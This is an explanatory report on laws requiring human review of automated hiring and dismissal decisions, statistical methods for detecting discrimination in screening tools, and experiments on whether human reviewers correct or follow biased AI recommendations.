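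British employers now have less reason to pretend that a person makes their screening decisions. An employer that admits its screening is automatic can usually continue, as long as applicants can ask for a human review. An employer that wrongly believes its managers are making the decisions will probably not offer that review, and so will break the law unintentionally.

### Colorado and Illinois

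Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 and covers tools that materially influence important decisions, including those about employment, even if a human makes the final choice. After an adverse decision, the employer must explain the tool's role and let the affected person correct wrong data and request meaningful human review.

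The right to review applies only as far as review is commercially reasonable. If an employer rejects 1,000 applicants for one position, only some of them would ask for review, which weakens any argument that reviewing them all would take too long. As in California, the state enforces the law and individuals cannot sue under it.

Illinois doesn't require human review. Since 1 January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell people that they use AI for these decisions. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but it doesn't require a person to review individual decisions either.

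Under an older Illinois law on video interviews, an employer that relies solely on AI analysis of a video to choose whom to interview in person must report to the state each year the race and ethnicity of the applicants it selects and rejects. Because of the word "solely", the employer doesn't have to report if a recruiter also takes part in the choice. Adding a reviewer can therefore remove the only figures that would show whether the tool treats groups differently.

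### Fifty dismissals in an hour

Suppose productivity software recommends that a company dismiss 50 warehouse workers. A manager has full authority to refuse, but looks only at a list of names and scores and approves every recommendation within an hour, an average of at most 72 seconds per person.

A manager who had spent the previous week reading the files and talking to the workers could sign all 50 decisions in an hour and satisfy all of these laws. Here the manager has seen only the scores, so the approvals add no information. If the employer has no other evidence of a review, it would probably fail all three tests, but the consequences differ a good deal.

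| Test | Where it applies | What the person must do | Result for the 50 dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Solely" | GDPR Article 22; the basic ban in SB 947 | Take a real part in the decision. EU guidelines require authority, competence and attention to all the relevant data; SB 947 has no definition. | In the EU, probably solely automated, so unlawful unless an exception and its safeguards apply. In California, the employer could argue that the manager's approval takes it outside this ban. |
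| "Primarily" | The duty to corroborate in SB 947 | Corroborate the decision with the tool's own data or other information, and reject an output that is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. | The employer relied primarily on the scores and nobody corroborated them, so it may not use them. Penalties would total $25,000 if each dismissal is one violation. A quick look at each productivity log might have been enough. |
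| "Meaningful" | Britain's 2025 Act; California's privacy rules have a similar test of "human involvement" | Be able to influence the result and use that power. In California, understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. | Probably not meaningful, despite the manager's authority. The employer can still use the software, but must give the workers information and, in Britain, human intervention on request. In California, it must offer an opt-out or a human appeal. |

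## How can an employer detect discrimination in a tool's results?

An employer detects discrimination in a tool's results mainly by recording what happened to each person, comparing groups, working out whether chance could explain any difference, and looking for the cause. It can do most of this without seeing inside the vendor's model. Even a manager who carefully studied all 50 recommended warehouse dismissals would also need to know who was not on the list to tell whether the software had singled out older workers.

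### What to record

For each application, the employer needs a record of the job, the date, the version of the tool, the tool's output, the cut-off in force, the reviewer's decision and the final result. The records must include people the tool rejected and people who gave up partway through a test. If a reviewer overrides the output, the system should store both decisions and the reason. If the reviewer's decision replaces the tool's recommendation in the file, nobody can tell later whether the tool or the reviewer produced a gap between groups.

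The employer also needs to know people's sex, ethnicity, age and other protected traits. Employers usually collect this information through a voluntary form, which they store apart from the application and link to it by a number. The analyst can then use the answers without the recruiter seeing them.

### Selection rates and the impact ratio

Suppose a CV-screening tool assesses 600 men and 400 women for an accounting job. It advances 180 of the men and 88 of the women, so the selection rates are 30% and 22%. The impact ratio is 22 divided by 30, or 0.73, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. At the men's rate, the tool would have advanced 120 women, 32 more than it did.

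A ratio below 0.8 does not prove discrimination, and a tool with a higher ratio may still discriminate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EEOC has called the threshold "merely a rule of thumb".

The ratio also depends on which result the analyst counts. If productivity software flags 2% of men and 4% of women for dismissal, it flags women at twice the rate of men. But if the analyst counts the people it did not flag, the rates are 98% and 96%, and the ratio is 0.98, which looks close to equal. For discipline and dismissal, comparing the rates of the bad outcome is better.

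### Could chance explain the gap?

Even a tool that treats men and women alike will rarely advance exactly the same share of each. The two-proportion test compares the gap with the variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. In the example, p is 268 out of 1,000, or 26.8%. The bottom of the formula, called the standard error, is 2.86 percentage points. The gap is 8 points, so z is 8 divided by 2.86, or about 2.8. If the tool treated the sexes alike, a gap this large in either direction would occur about once in 200 hiring rounds.

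Statisticians usually call a result significant when z is above 1.96, which chance alone would produce 5% of the time. American courts use a similar standard. In 1977, the Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" makes chance an unlikely explanation.

The ratio and the test can disagree:

| Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
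| 180 of 600 (30%) | 88 of 400 (22%) | 0.73 | 2.8 |
| 15 of 50 (30%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| 6,000 of 20,000 (30%) | 5,400 of 20,000 (27%) | 0.90 | 6.6 |

With 50 applicants of each sex, the ratio is as low as before, but selecting four more women would make the rates equal. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time. An employer that used only the four-fifths rule might abandon a good tool.

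Finding no statistically significant difference in a small sample does not show that the tool is fair. An employer needs about 470 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between selection rates of 30% and 22%. A small company may need several years of results, or figures from the vendor's other customers, for the test to be useful.

With 20,000 applicants of each sex, the ratio passes comfortably, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. The tool advanced 600 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate. The test alone would also be a poor guide, because at this volume even 30% against 29% gives a z of about 2.2. The employer needs the test to judge whether a gap is likely to be real, and either the ratio or the number of people affected to judge how much it matters.

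The Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC has proposed to withdraw, address both problems. They treat a smaller difference as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and they recognize that a larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers. This approach is sensible even if the guidelines are withdrawn.

An employer that tests for gaps between groups in 40 jobs at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about two false alarms even if the tool is fair in all of them. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this in the pymetrics data. A simpler precaution is to check whether a gap reappears among the next few hundred applicants.

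### Why each stage needs its own figures

Suppose recruiters read the CVs of the 268 people the tool advanced, and invite 90 of the 180 men (50%) and 50 of the 88 women (57%) to an interview. From application to interview, the selection rates are now 15% for men and 12.5% for women. The ratio is 0.83 and z is 1.1, so an employer that examined only the interview list would find nothing wrong.

But the women the tool rejected could still have a claim, as in *Connecticut v. Teal*. If the recruiters had instead read all 1,000 CVs and overridden some of the tool's decisions, the employer would also want to compare the override rates for men and women. Recruiters who reinstate 10% of the rejected men and 5% of the rejected women add to the gap.

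### How combining jobs can mislead

Vendors often report one figure for all the jobs a tool covers. That can hide a gap in every one of them, as it does here:

| Job | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre | 50 of 100 (50%) | 95 of 250 (38%) | 0.76 |
| Accounts office | 80 of 400 (20%) | 35 of 250 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 130 of 500 (26%) | 130 of 500 (26%) | 1.00 |

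The tool advances women at a lower rate than men in both jobs, but more women applied to the call centre, where it advances a larger share of applicants. As a result, men and women advance at exactly the same overall rate. For each job alone, z is only about 2. A Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares men and women within each job and then adds up the differences, gives a z of about 2.8.

Combining results from different jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any of them. Suppose the tool advances half of call-centre applicants and a tenth of accounts applicants, with the same rates for men and women in each job. If 400 men apply to the call centre and 100 to accounts, while 100 women apply to the call centre and 400 to accounts, the tool advances 42% of men and 18% of women overall, a ratio of 0.43.

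The remedy is to compare like with like. Kaya and Bogers use a measure called conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates among comparable people:

P(selected | woman, Q) = P(selected | man, Q)

Q is the set of people the analyst considers comparable, such as everyone qualified for one type of job. Dividing the left side by the right gives a conditional impact ratio. Kaya and Bogers calculated this ratio for 87 job categories at the Danish portal Jobindex and found that women were over-represented among the people recruiters contacted in only 13. In childcare, women made up 63.7% of the CVs, but recruiters contacted men at a higher rate.

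The conditional ratio depends on the choice of Q. In the accounting example, suppose the tool rejects everyone with a gap of more than six months in their employment, which is 60 of the 600 men and 136 of the 400 women. An analyst who thinks "qualified" means an unbroken work history will compare only the other 540 men and 264 women. The tool advanced 180 of those men and 88 of those women, exactly a third of each, so the conditional ratio is 1.0. The tool looks fair because the analyst has excluded the people it unfairly rejected for their employment gaps.

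Before an employer controls for a qualification when comparing groups' results, it should have evidence that the job requires that qualification. A licence that an accountant must hold by law is a safe choice. Past performance ratings, previous salary and the tool's own score are much riskier, because bias may already have shaped them.

### Finding the cause and changing the tool

In this example, breaking down the results by employment gap can hide the problem, but it also shows the cause. Every rejected group needs the same scrutiny. To find where the difference between men and women appears, the analyst can compare people with and without a given feature, results before and after a software update, or answers to each screening question.

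Next, the employer, or the vendor on its behalf, tests the career-gap rule by rerunning the 1,000 applications with the rule switched off. If people with gaps then advance at the same rate as everyone else, the tool selects 200 men and 133 women, or 33% of each. That is strong evidence that the rule caused the disparity. If the disparity only narrows, something else is contributing, and the employer keeps looking for it.

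The employer should then drop the rule for everybody, since American law forbids different cut-offs for men and women. If the job is still open, the employer can reconsider the 196 people the rule excluded. It also needs to repeat the whole calculation on new applicants, because the revised tool may have a different problem. If nobody can find the cause, or the vendor refuses to change the software, the employer can stop using the output to reject people while it investigates or finds another tool.

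The employer should keep a record of this work. Courts in California and Connecticut may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### Changing only the name

An employer that has just bought a tool has no results to count but can still run the kind of name-swap test that researchers use on language models.

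Suppose the employer submits 1,000 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. In 940 pairs, the tool gives both versions the same answer. In 45 pairs it advances only the man, and in 15 only the woman. The man's version therefore has a selection rate 3 percentage points higher. McNemar's test, designed for matched pairs, uses only the 60 pairs with different answers:

z = (45 − 15) / √(45 + 15) = 3.9

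A good test uses real CVs for the job and the same prompt and settings that recruiters will use. It also needs several names for each group, because one name may suggest an age or social class as well as a sex or ethnicity. Some tools can give the same CV different scores on different runs, so the analyst should submit each version several times.

The accounting tool would pass this test, because it would still reject a woman with a career gap under a man's name. The test cannot detect bias that works through a postcode, a women's college or a gap in employment unless someone changes those details too. The woman who reapplied to iTutorGroup with a later date of birth ran a version of the test, and it worked because the software was screening applicants by age.

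Name swaps also can't show what recruiters do with the output. They don't work well for games and live interviews, where no one can change only the applicant's sex and hold her performance constant. They are most useful before a tool goes live and after each update, when counting real outcomes would take months.

### When the employer doesn't know who belongs to which group

Many applicants don't answer questions about their ethnicity or sex. Gerchick and colleagues work out how much difference the missing answers could make. If x people did not answer, the true selection rate for a group lies between two extremes:

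selected / (applicants + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

To calculate the limits, an analyst assumes that everyone whose data is missing belongs to the group, and that they all failed (for the lower limit) or all passed (for the upper limit). If another 100 people applied for the accounting job without giving their sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 88 out of 500 (17.6%) to 188 out of 500 (37.6%). If the men's rate stays at 30%, the impact ratio could range from 0.59 to 1.25. These assumptions are extreme, but the results show why an analyst should report how many people did not answer.

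Another option is to infer the missing information. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in September 2021 to keep recruiters from taking it into account. This also made it harder to check whether recruiters were treating women fairly. Kaya and Bogers therefore assigned each person the most common gender for their first name, based on about 600,000 names with self-reported genders. The method classified 94.5% of people, almost always correctly. The main trends also held when the researchers used only self-reported data.

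Ethnicity is much harder to infer. American analysts often combine a person's surname with their address, but many Black and white Americans share surnames. Random classification errors usually make a real gap look smaller. If the true rates are 30% and 22% in two equally large groups, and the method assigns 10% of each group to the other, the measured rates are 29.2% and 22.8%, and the gap shrinks from 8 points to 6.4. Inference is reasonable for finding problems across thousands of people, but nobody should use it to decide anything about an individual.

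In the EU, the GDPR has been another obstacle because it gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and union membership. An employer could therefore find it legally safer not to collect the data that would reveal discrimination. Sex and age are not on the list, so comparing results by sex or age was already easier.

The AI Act originally let vendors of high-risk tools use specially protected data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 regulation that postponed the Act's duties for those tools also extended this permission to employers that use them. The permission applies only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be good enough. The company must restrict access to the protected data and delete it once the bias is corrected. Applicants still don't have to answer questions asking for this data.

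### People who belong to more than one group

Separate figures for sex and race can miss discrimination against a group defined by both. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and a tool advances 40 Black men, 40 white women, 30 white men and 20 Black women. Men pass at 35% and women at 30%, a ratio of 0.86. White and Black applicants also pass at 35% and 30%, respectively. But Black women pass at half the rate of Black men or white women, and the z-score for either comparison is 3.1.

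Each further division leaves fewer people to count, and an employer that adds age and disability will soon have groups of three or four. For groups that small, complaints and individual files are more informative than a ratio.

### What New York City's audits calculate

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 as the world's first law to require employers to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use a covered tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day.

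The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) that employers already report these categories to the EEOC. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, and it can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

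For a tool that gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median, which can hide large differences among the top scorers. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of those shares is 1.0. But an employer that interviews only the top 10% may find twice as many men as women in that group, and none of the required figures would show it.

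The city's guidance, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that this law doesn't require an employer to act if the audit finds a disparity, although discrimination law still applies. The guidance sets no standard for statistical significance and forbids auditors to infer anyone's sex or race. An employer can use combined data from several companies, even if they were hiring for different types of job, but only if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

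When there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, for which the city sets no requirements. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of the audit reports they collected. Some auditors used a random-number function to generate applicants' scores, so the results contained no information about the tool. Another used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

They also found "silent duplicates," where different employers appeared to publish results from the same analysis. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools seemed to overlap in this way. The reports may have used data combined from several employers, which the law allows. But a job applicant reading JetBlue's audit could not tell how much of it concerned JetBlue.

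The auditor must be independent of the employer and the vendor, though one of them normally pays for the work. Brookings compares two earlier voluntary audits to show how much audits can vary. HireVue hired a consultancy that read the documents for one assessment and interviewed people, but did not analyse the company's data or models. Researchers from Northeastern University examined seven pymetrics models, with access to data and source code, and received their funding before they delivered the results. Brookings argues that auditors should have this kind of access, choose a representative sample of models, and not assume that the company is acting in good faith, which is much more than Local Law 144 requires.

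### How a human decision-maker takes a tool outside the law

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached in another way.

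If a recruiter gives a tool's score the same weight as the applicant's experience, the law does not cover the tool, even if its scores disadvantage Black applicants and change many of the results. An employer can also claim that its recruiters use their own judgement when they actually follow the score, and an outsider would struggle to disprove this. Adding a reviewer can therefore let an employer avoid measuring the tool's results, as it can under the Illinois law on video interviews.

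Software that searches for potential candidates is also exempt, because those people have not applied for a job. This exemption covers much of what the newest hiring agents do.

### How few employers published audits

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits for more than a year and found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though they may have missed some because the city has no central collection. When an employer has published no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law, doesn't use a tool, or has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. This is the main difficulty in interpreting such numbers, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from it.

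Only 13 of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023 were followed by another in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year while the employer uses the tool.

The published results look better or worse depending on whether one counts individual ratios or whole audits. *Null Compliance* collected 13 reports, in which 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. In the larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because one report can contain dozens of ratios. All of the low ratios appeared when auditors compared people by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

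Missing data makes even good results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those with complete data. Under the extreme assumptions described above, 70% of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8. If applicants who did not answer had the same mix of backgrounds as those who did, the figure would be 28%.

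### Enforcement in New York

Enforcement of the law was limited in its first two years. Mayuga (2025), then DCWP's commissioner, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. The agency had also received few complaints.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's work that helped explain why. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a working hotline would miss most violations, because DCWP asks people who complain to name the tool, and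 an applicant whose employer didn't give the required notice has no easy way to find out which tool was used.

DCWP had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Researchers had already identified all 32 as publishing audits, so the check could not have caught an employer that had published nothing.

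Timko and Schmidt report that the agency fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, get technical help from another city office and examine audits more thoroughly. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect tougher enforcement.

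It is unclear whether the city has since fined anyone under the law. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that DCWP began proactive investigations in January and issued its first "real fines". The article names no employer, case or amount, and it mistakenly cites Connecticut's AI law by the number of a Colorado bill. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation was still warning employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk. The fines should count as unconfirmed until the city or a fined employer provides details.

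Tougher enforcement is still plausible. DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff. It also has a new research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools.

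## Do reviewers correct a biased recommendation or follow it?

Reviewers sometimes correct a biased recommendation and sometimes follow it, depending largely on how they work. In an American experiment, people who had four minutes to compare equally good CVs mostly followed a biased tool's suggestions. At Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters who also ran their own searches contacted a more balanced group of candidates than the software proposed.

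The answer also matters for New York City's audit law, which exempts tools that don't dominate a decision. That exemption is easier to defend if recruiters judge candidates independently of the tool's score.

### Equally good CVs and a biased tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, to screen candidates for 16 occupations. Eight were well paid, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and eight were badly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. The researchers call these high-status and low-status jobs.

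In each round, a participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. ChatGPT wrote the work histories. The researchers used the four that other people had rated most alike in quality, and added names and memberships of student or heritage groups to indicate race. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the tool never recommended him. All the names were men's, so the experiment did not test bias against women.

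The researchers simulated the tool, which let them set its bias. Participants did the first round without it, then did three rounds in random order, one each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The neutral set named one white candidate and one who was not white, and the severely biased set named two candidates from the same group. For the moderate bias, the researchers used the rate at which they had found three real language models to favour white candidates, and reversed it for some participants.

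Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers estimated how often white candidates got two of the three places. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | How often the tool favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
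| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Under moderate bias, the rate at which participants chose white candidates was statistically indistinguishable from the tool's. They resisted severe bias only slightly. The results for low-status jobs were similar. Participants chose white candidates 85% of the time when the tool recommended only white candidates, and 14% of the time when it recommended only non-white candidates.

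A figure of 90% corresponds to selection rates of about 95% for white candidates and 55% for the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. It doesn't mean that nine in ten of the people chosen were white, because at least one place always went to each group. Moderate bias gives a ratio of about 0.71, which is also below the four-fifths threshold. Without the tool, the two groups' selection rates were almost equal.

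The researchers excluded 345 of the 2,300 rounds because participants picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because the first participants had seen some recommendations in the wrong proportions. This left 1,526 rounds by 528 people. Most of them had presumably read enough to recognise an unsuitable CV, so inattention alone is a poor explanation for the result.

Distrusting the tool only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who thought its recommendations were poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the tool strongly favoured the other group. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, choices changed by an average of 4% when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when the bias went against them. People may recognise a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one. That is a problem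 for anyone reviewing current language models, several of which favour Black or female candidates in name-swap tests.

The experiment also tested a possible remedy, an implicit association test, which some participants took before screening any CVs and the rest took afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures suggesting high or low status, and some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking it first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs, by about 13%. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant overall effect that depended on the job's status, but no comparison between two specific conditions was significant. The result justifies another experiment but is not yet strong enough for employers to rely on.

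The four main candidates in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were equally qualified, which made the tool's advice very easy to follow. Participants could accept it without choosing a weaker candidate, and a reasonable person might have used it to break a tie. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate. But real applicant pools contain many near-ties, and if a tool settles them all in favor of the same group, it creates a disparity.

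The participants had no good way to detect the bias. Each of them saw the severely biased tool only once, and a single recommendation of two white candidates is unremarkable. They were reviewing individual cases, and only the researchers, who had everyone's results, could see the pattern. The participants were also not professional recruiters. When asked about their experience of hiring or managing people, they most often answered "a small amount", although experience made no clear difference to their choices.

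### Recruiters who search for themselves

The most encouraging evidence comes from real recruitment at Jobindex, the Danish job portal. Kaya, who works there, and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months from April 2023. Recruiters consulted the software's list of 100 candidates for 37,070 of these jobs before doing their own search, and skipped the list for the other 21,695.

The study compares women's selection rate with men's, so a ratio of 1 means parity:

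| Candidates | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top picks | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who consulted the list | 0.85 |
| – of these, taken from the list | 0.79 |
| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

For each job, Kaya and Bogers counted as "top picks" as many names from the top of the list as the recruiter actually contacted. The ratio of 0.70 therefore means that if Jobindex had let the software contact people automatically, the software would have chosen 70 women for every 100 men from equal numbers of each.

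Recruiters improved on the AI's list as they examined it. The ratio was 0.65 among the candidates whose entries they saw there, 0.74 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.79 among those they contacted. However, the ratios of 0.79, 0.88 and 0.85 imply that only about a quarter of the people they contacted came from the AI's list, and that most came from their own searches.

Recruiters were probably not deliberately choosing women, because Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and sex from the search results. A career history can hint at someone's sex, but the simpler explanation is that recruiters and the software assessed the same people by different criteria. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned an older bias from when recruiters could still see names and photos.

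They conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest lists, and describe the combination as "more than the sum of its parts". The evidence is weaker than it looks because recruiters chose when to consult the AI, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The jobs where they consulted it may therefore differ in other ways from the jobs where they didn't.

The AI's own lists suggest that the jobs where recruiters consulted it differed from the rest, either in the jobs themselves or in the available candidates. Its top picks had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters consulted it and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies about 0.68 for the rest. Recruiters had no influence on those picks, so the difference of about 0.03 must come from the jobs and the available candidates. That difference is most of the 0.04 by which recruiters who used the AI outperformed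 those who didn't.

Comparisons within the same jobs are more reliable. Where recruiters consulted the list, the ratio was 0.71 for the AI's top picks, 0.79 for the people recruiters took from the list and 0.88 for the people they found later. The last figure may be higher simply because recruiters who have already contacted the men near the top of the list have to look for somebody else, and the suitable women whom the AI ranked too low are still available.

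None of these ratios adjusts for who was qualified for which job. Kaya and Bogers compared the people contacted with everyone whose CV was online that month, so the mix of vacancies may explain part of the gap. The portal's data also show only who replied with interest, not who was eventually hired. Recruiters with more balanced lists got about as many positive replies as the others.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

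*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The "applicants" were 528 people in Italy and Germany who had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the summer of 2023, 706 human-resources professionals each made twelve choices between two applicants and were paid according to how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved. Another 705 professionals, from banking, did a similar task about lending money.

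About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had a "generic" AI that took sex and nationality into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that used only age, education, income and an interview score. The researchers told participants which kind they had and that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. The screen showed each applicant's characteristics, a grade for each characteristic the AI used, and an overall grade.

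Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) said in summary that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

This led them to hire weaker applicants. Their hires had solved about 60 sums on average, roughly what choosing at random would have produced, while the applicants recommended by the generic AI had solved 65 and those recommended by the fair AI 61. The generic AI's advantage is probably exaggerated, because the researchers had trained it on the same 528 people it later graded.

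Professionals who ignored the AI were still affected by its bias. Without any AI, they chose women somewhat more often than men, and with the fair AI this difference disappeared. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the team's conference paper, reports that they discriminated against women when they used the generic AI. In the full report's detailed results, the generic AI only reduced the disadvantage for men overall, and the preference for women reversed only among male participants. Both accounts show that the generic AI moved choices towards men. It also moved choices away from Italian applicants, and the Italian professionals changed their choices the most.

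A tool's advice can affect who gets hired even when reviewers mostly ignore it. A reviewer who follows the tool one time in ten and otherwise tosses a coin between two applicants will choose the recommended one 55% of the time. If the tool always recommends a man over a woman, women get 45% of the jobs, or 0.82 times as many as men. The reviewer's own choices vary from case to case and don't offset the tool's consistent bias.

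Reviewers can also undo the benefit of a fair tool. German professionals preferred German applicants whether or not they had the fair AI. People's stated preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one. Kaya and Bogers cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers received lists with equal numbers of men and women. Gender bias disappeared in some occupations but persisted where people had strong preferences.

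An employer could not have discovered any of this by asking the participants. Those with the fair AI rated it no fairer than the others rated the generic one, even though the researchers had explained the difference. People who said they had relied on the AI followed it no more often than those who said they hadn't. In later interviews, 13 participants tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so even a reviewer who recognises the bias may do little to resist a recommendation that suits the employer.

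### Two models with different effects on the same task

*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) used a task with a right answer. In the European experiment, no single choice was obviously wrong, because participants weren't told how the applicants had performed. Here, online workers read eight short biographies and had to find the four people who belonged to a given occupation. The other four came from a similar one, so a participant looking for surgeons, for example, also saw physicians. Each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, and the researchers removed the names as far as they could.

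Some participants worked alone. The others saw recommendations from one of three sources: a neural network, a simpler model that counts words, or a random choice. The screen looked the same for all three sources and gave no reasons for the recommendations, so participants could judge a source only by what it recommended.

Participants working alone correctly identified 52% to 61% of the people in each occupation, while the two trained models identified 78% to 89%. Participants who saw the neural network's recommendations identified 61% to 70%, and those who saw the word-counting model's identified 66% to 75%. Both models' recommendations improved participants' accuracy, but in every occupation participants using a model were less accurate than that model alone.

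The effect on bias differed much more. The figures below are each condition's rate of correctly identifying women minus its rate for men, in percentage points, so a negative number means men were correctly identified more often. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

| Condition | Paralegal | Physician | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +9* | −2 | −6 |
| Neural network alone | +11* | +9* | −7* |
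| People with the neural network | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| Word-counting model alone | +23* | +5 | −16* |
| People with the word-counting model | +15* | +6 | −16* |
| People with random recommendations | +7 | 0 | −13* |

People who used the neural network ended up with no significant gap in any occupation. The paper attributes this to the network having no significant bias, but the reported results show a significant bias in all three occupations. The participants therefore seem to have removed the network's bias. Those who used the word-counting model reproduced its full gap for surgeons and about two thirds of its gap for paralegals.

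The random recommendations had no systematic bias, yet participants who saw them had a 13-point gap for surgeons, more than twice the gap of those working alone. Some of the difference between the two models may therefore be due to chance or to people's own assumptions about surgeons.

The stronger evidence that people follow recommendations is how often they accepted wrong ones. When the word-counting model was wrong about someone, participants agreed with it 70% to 81% of the time, depending on the occupation. The range was 50% to 66% for the neural network and 56% to 67% for random recommendations. Working alone, people misclassified 39% to 48% of the candidates, so even random recommendations caused extra errors. They didn't significantly lower overall accuracy because they were also right about half the time.

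Peng and colleagues suspect that people trusted the word-counting model because they could make sense of its choices. A tool may be harder to oversee when its mistakes look reasonable. The experiment was run in 2019 with people recruited on a general crowdsourcing site, so it is weak evidence of how recruiters respond to today's language models, which can also give fluent reasons for a bad recommendation.

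### Managers who overruled a useful test

An override helps only if the reviewer's judgement is more accurate than the tool's recommendation. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined this at 15 companies hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service work, comparable to data entry or call-centre jobs. The companies introduced an online test of technical skills, personality and reasoning that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the colour and were encouraged to consider it, but could hire whomever they liked.

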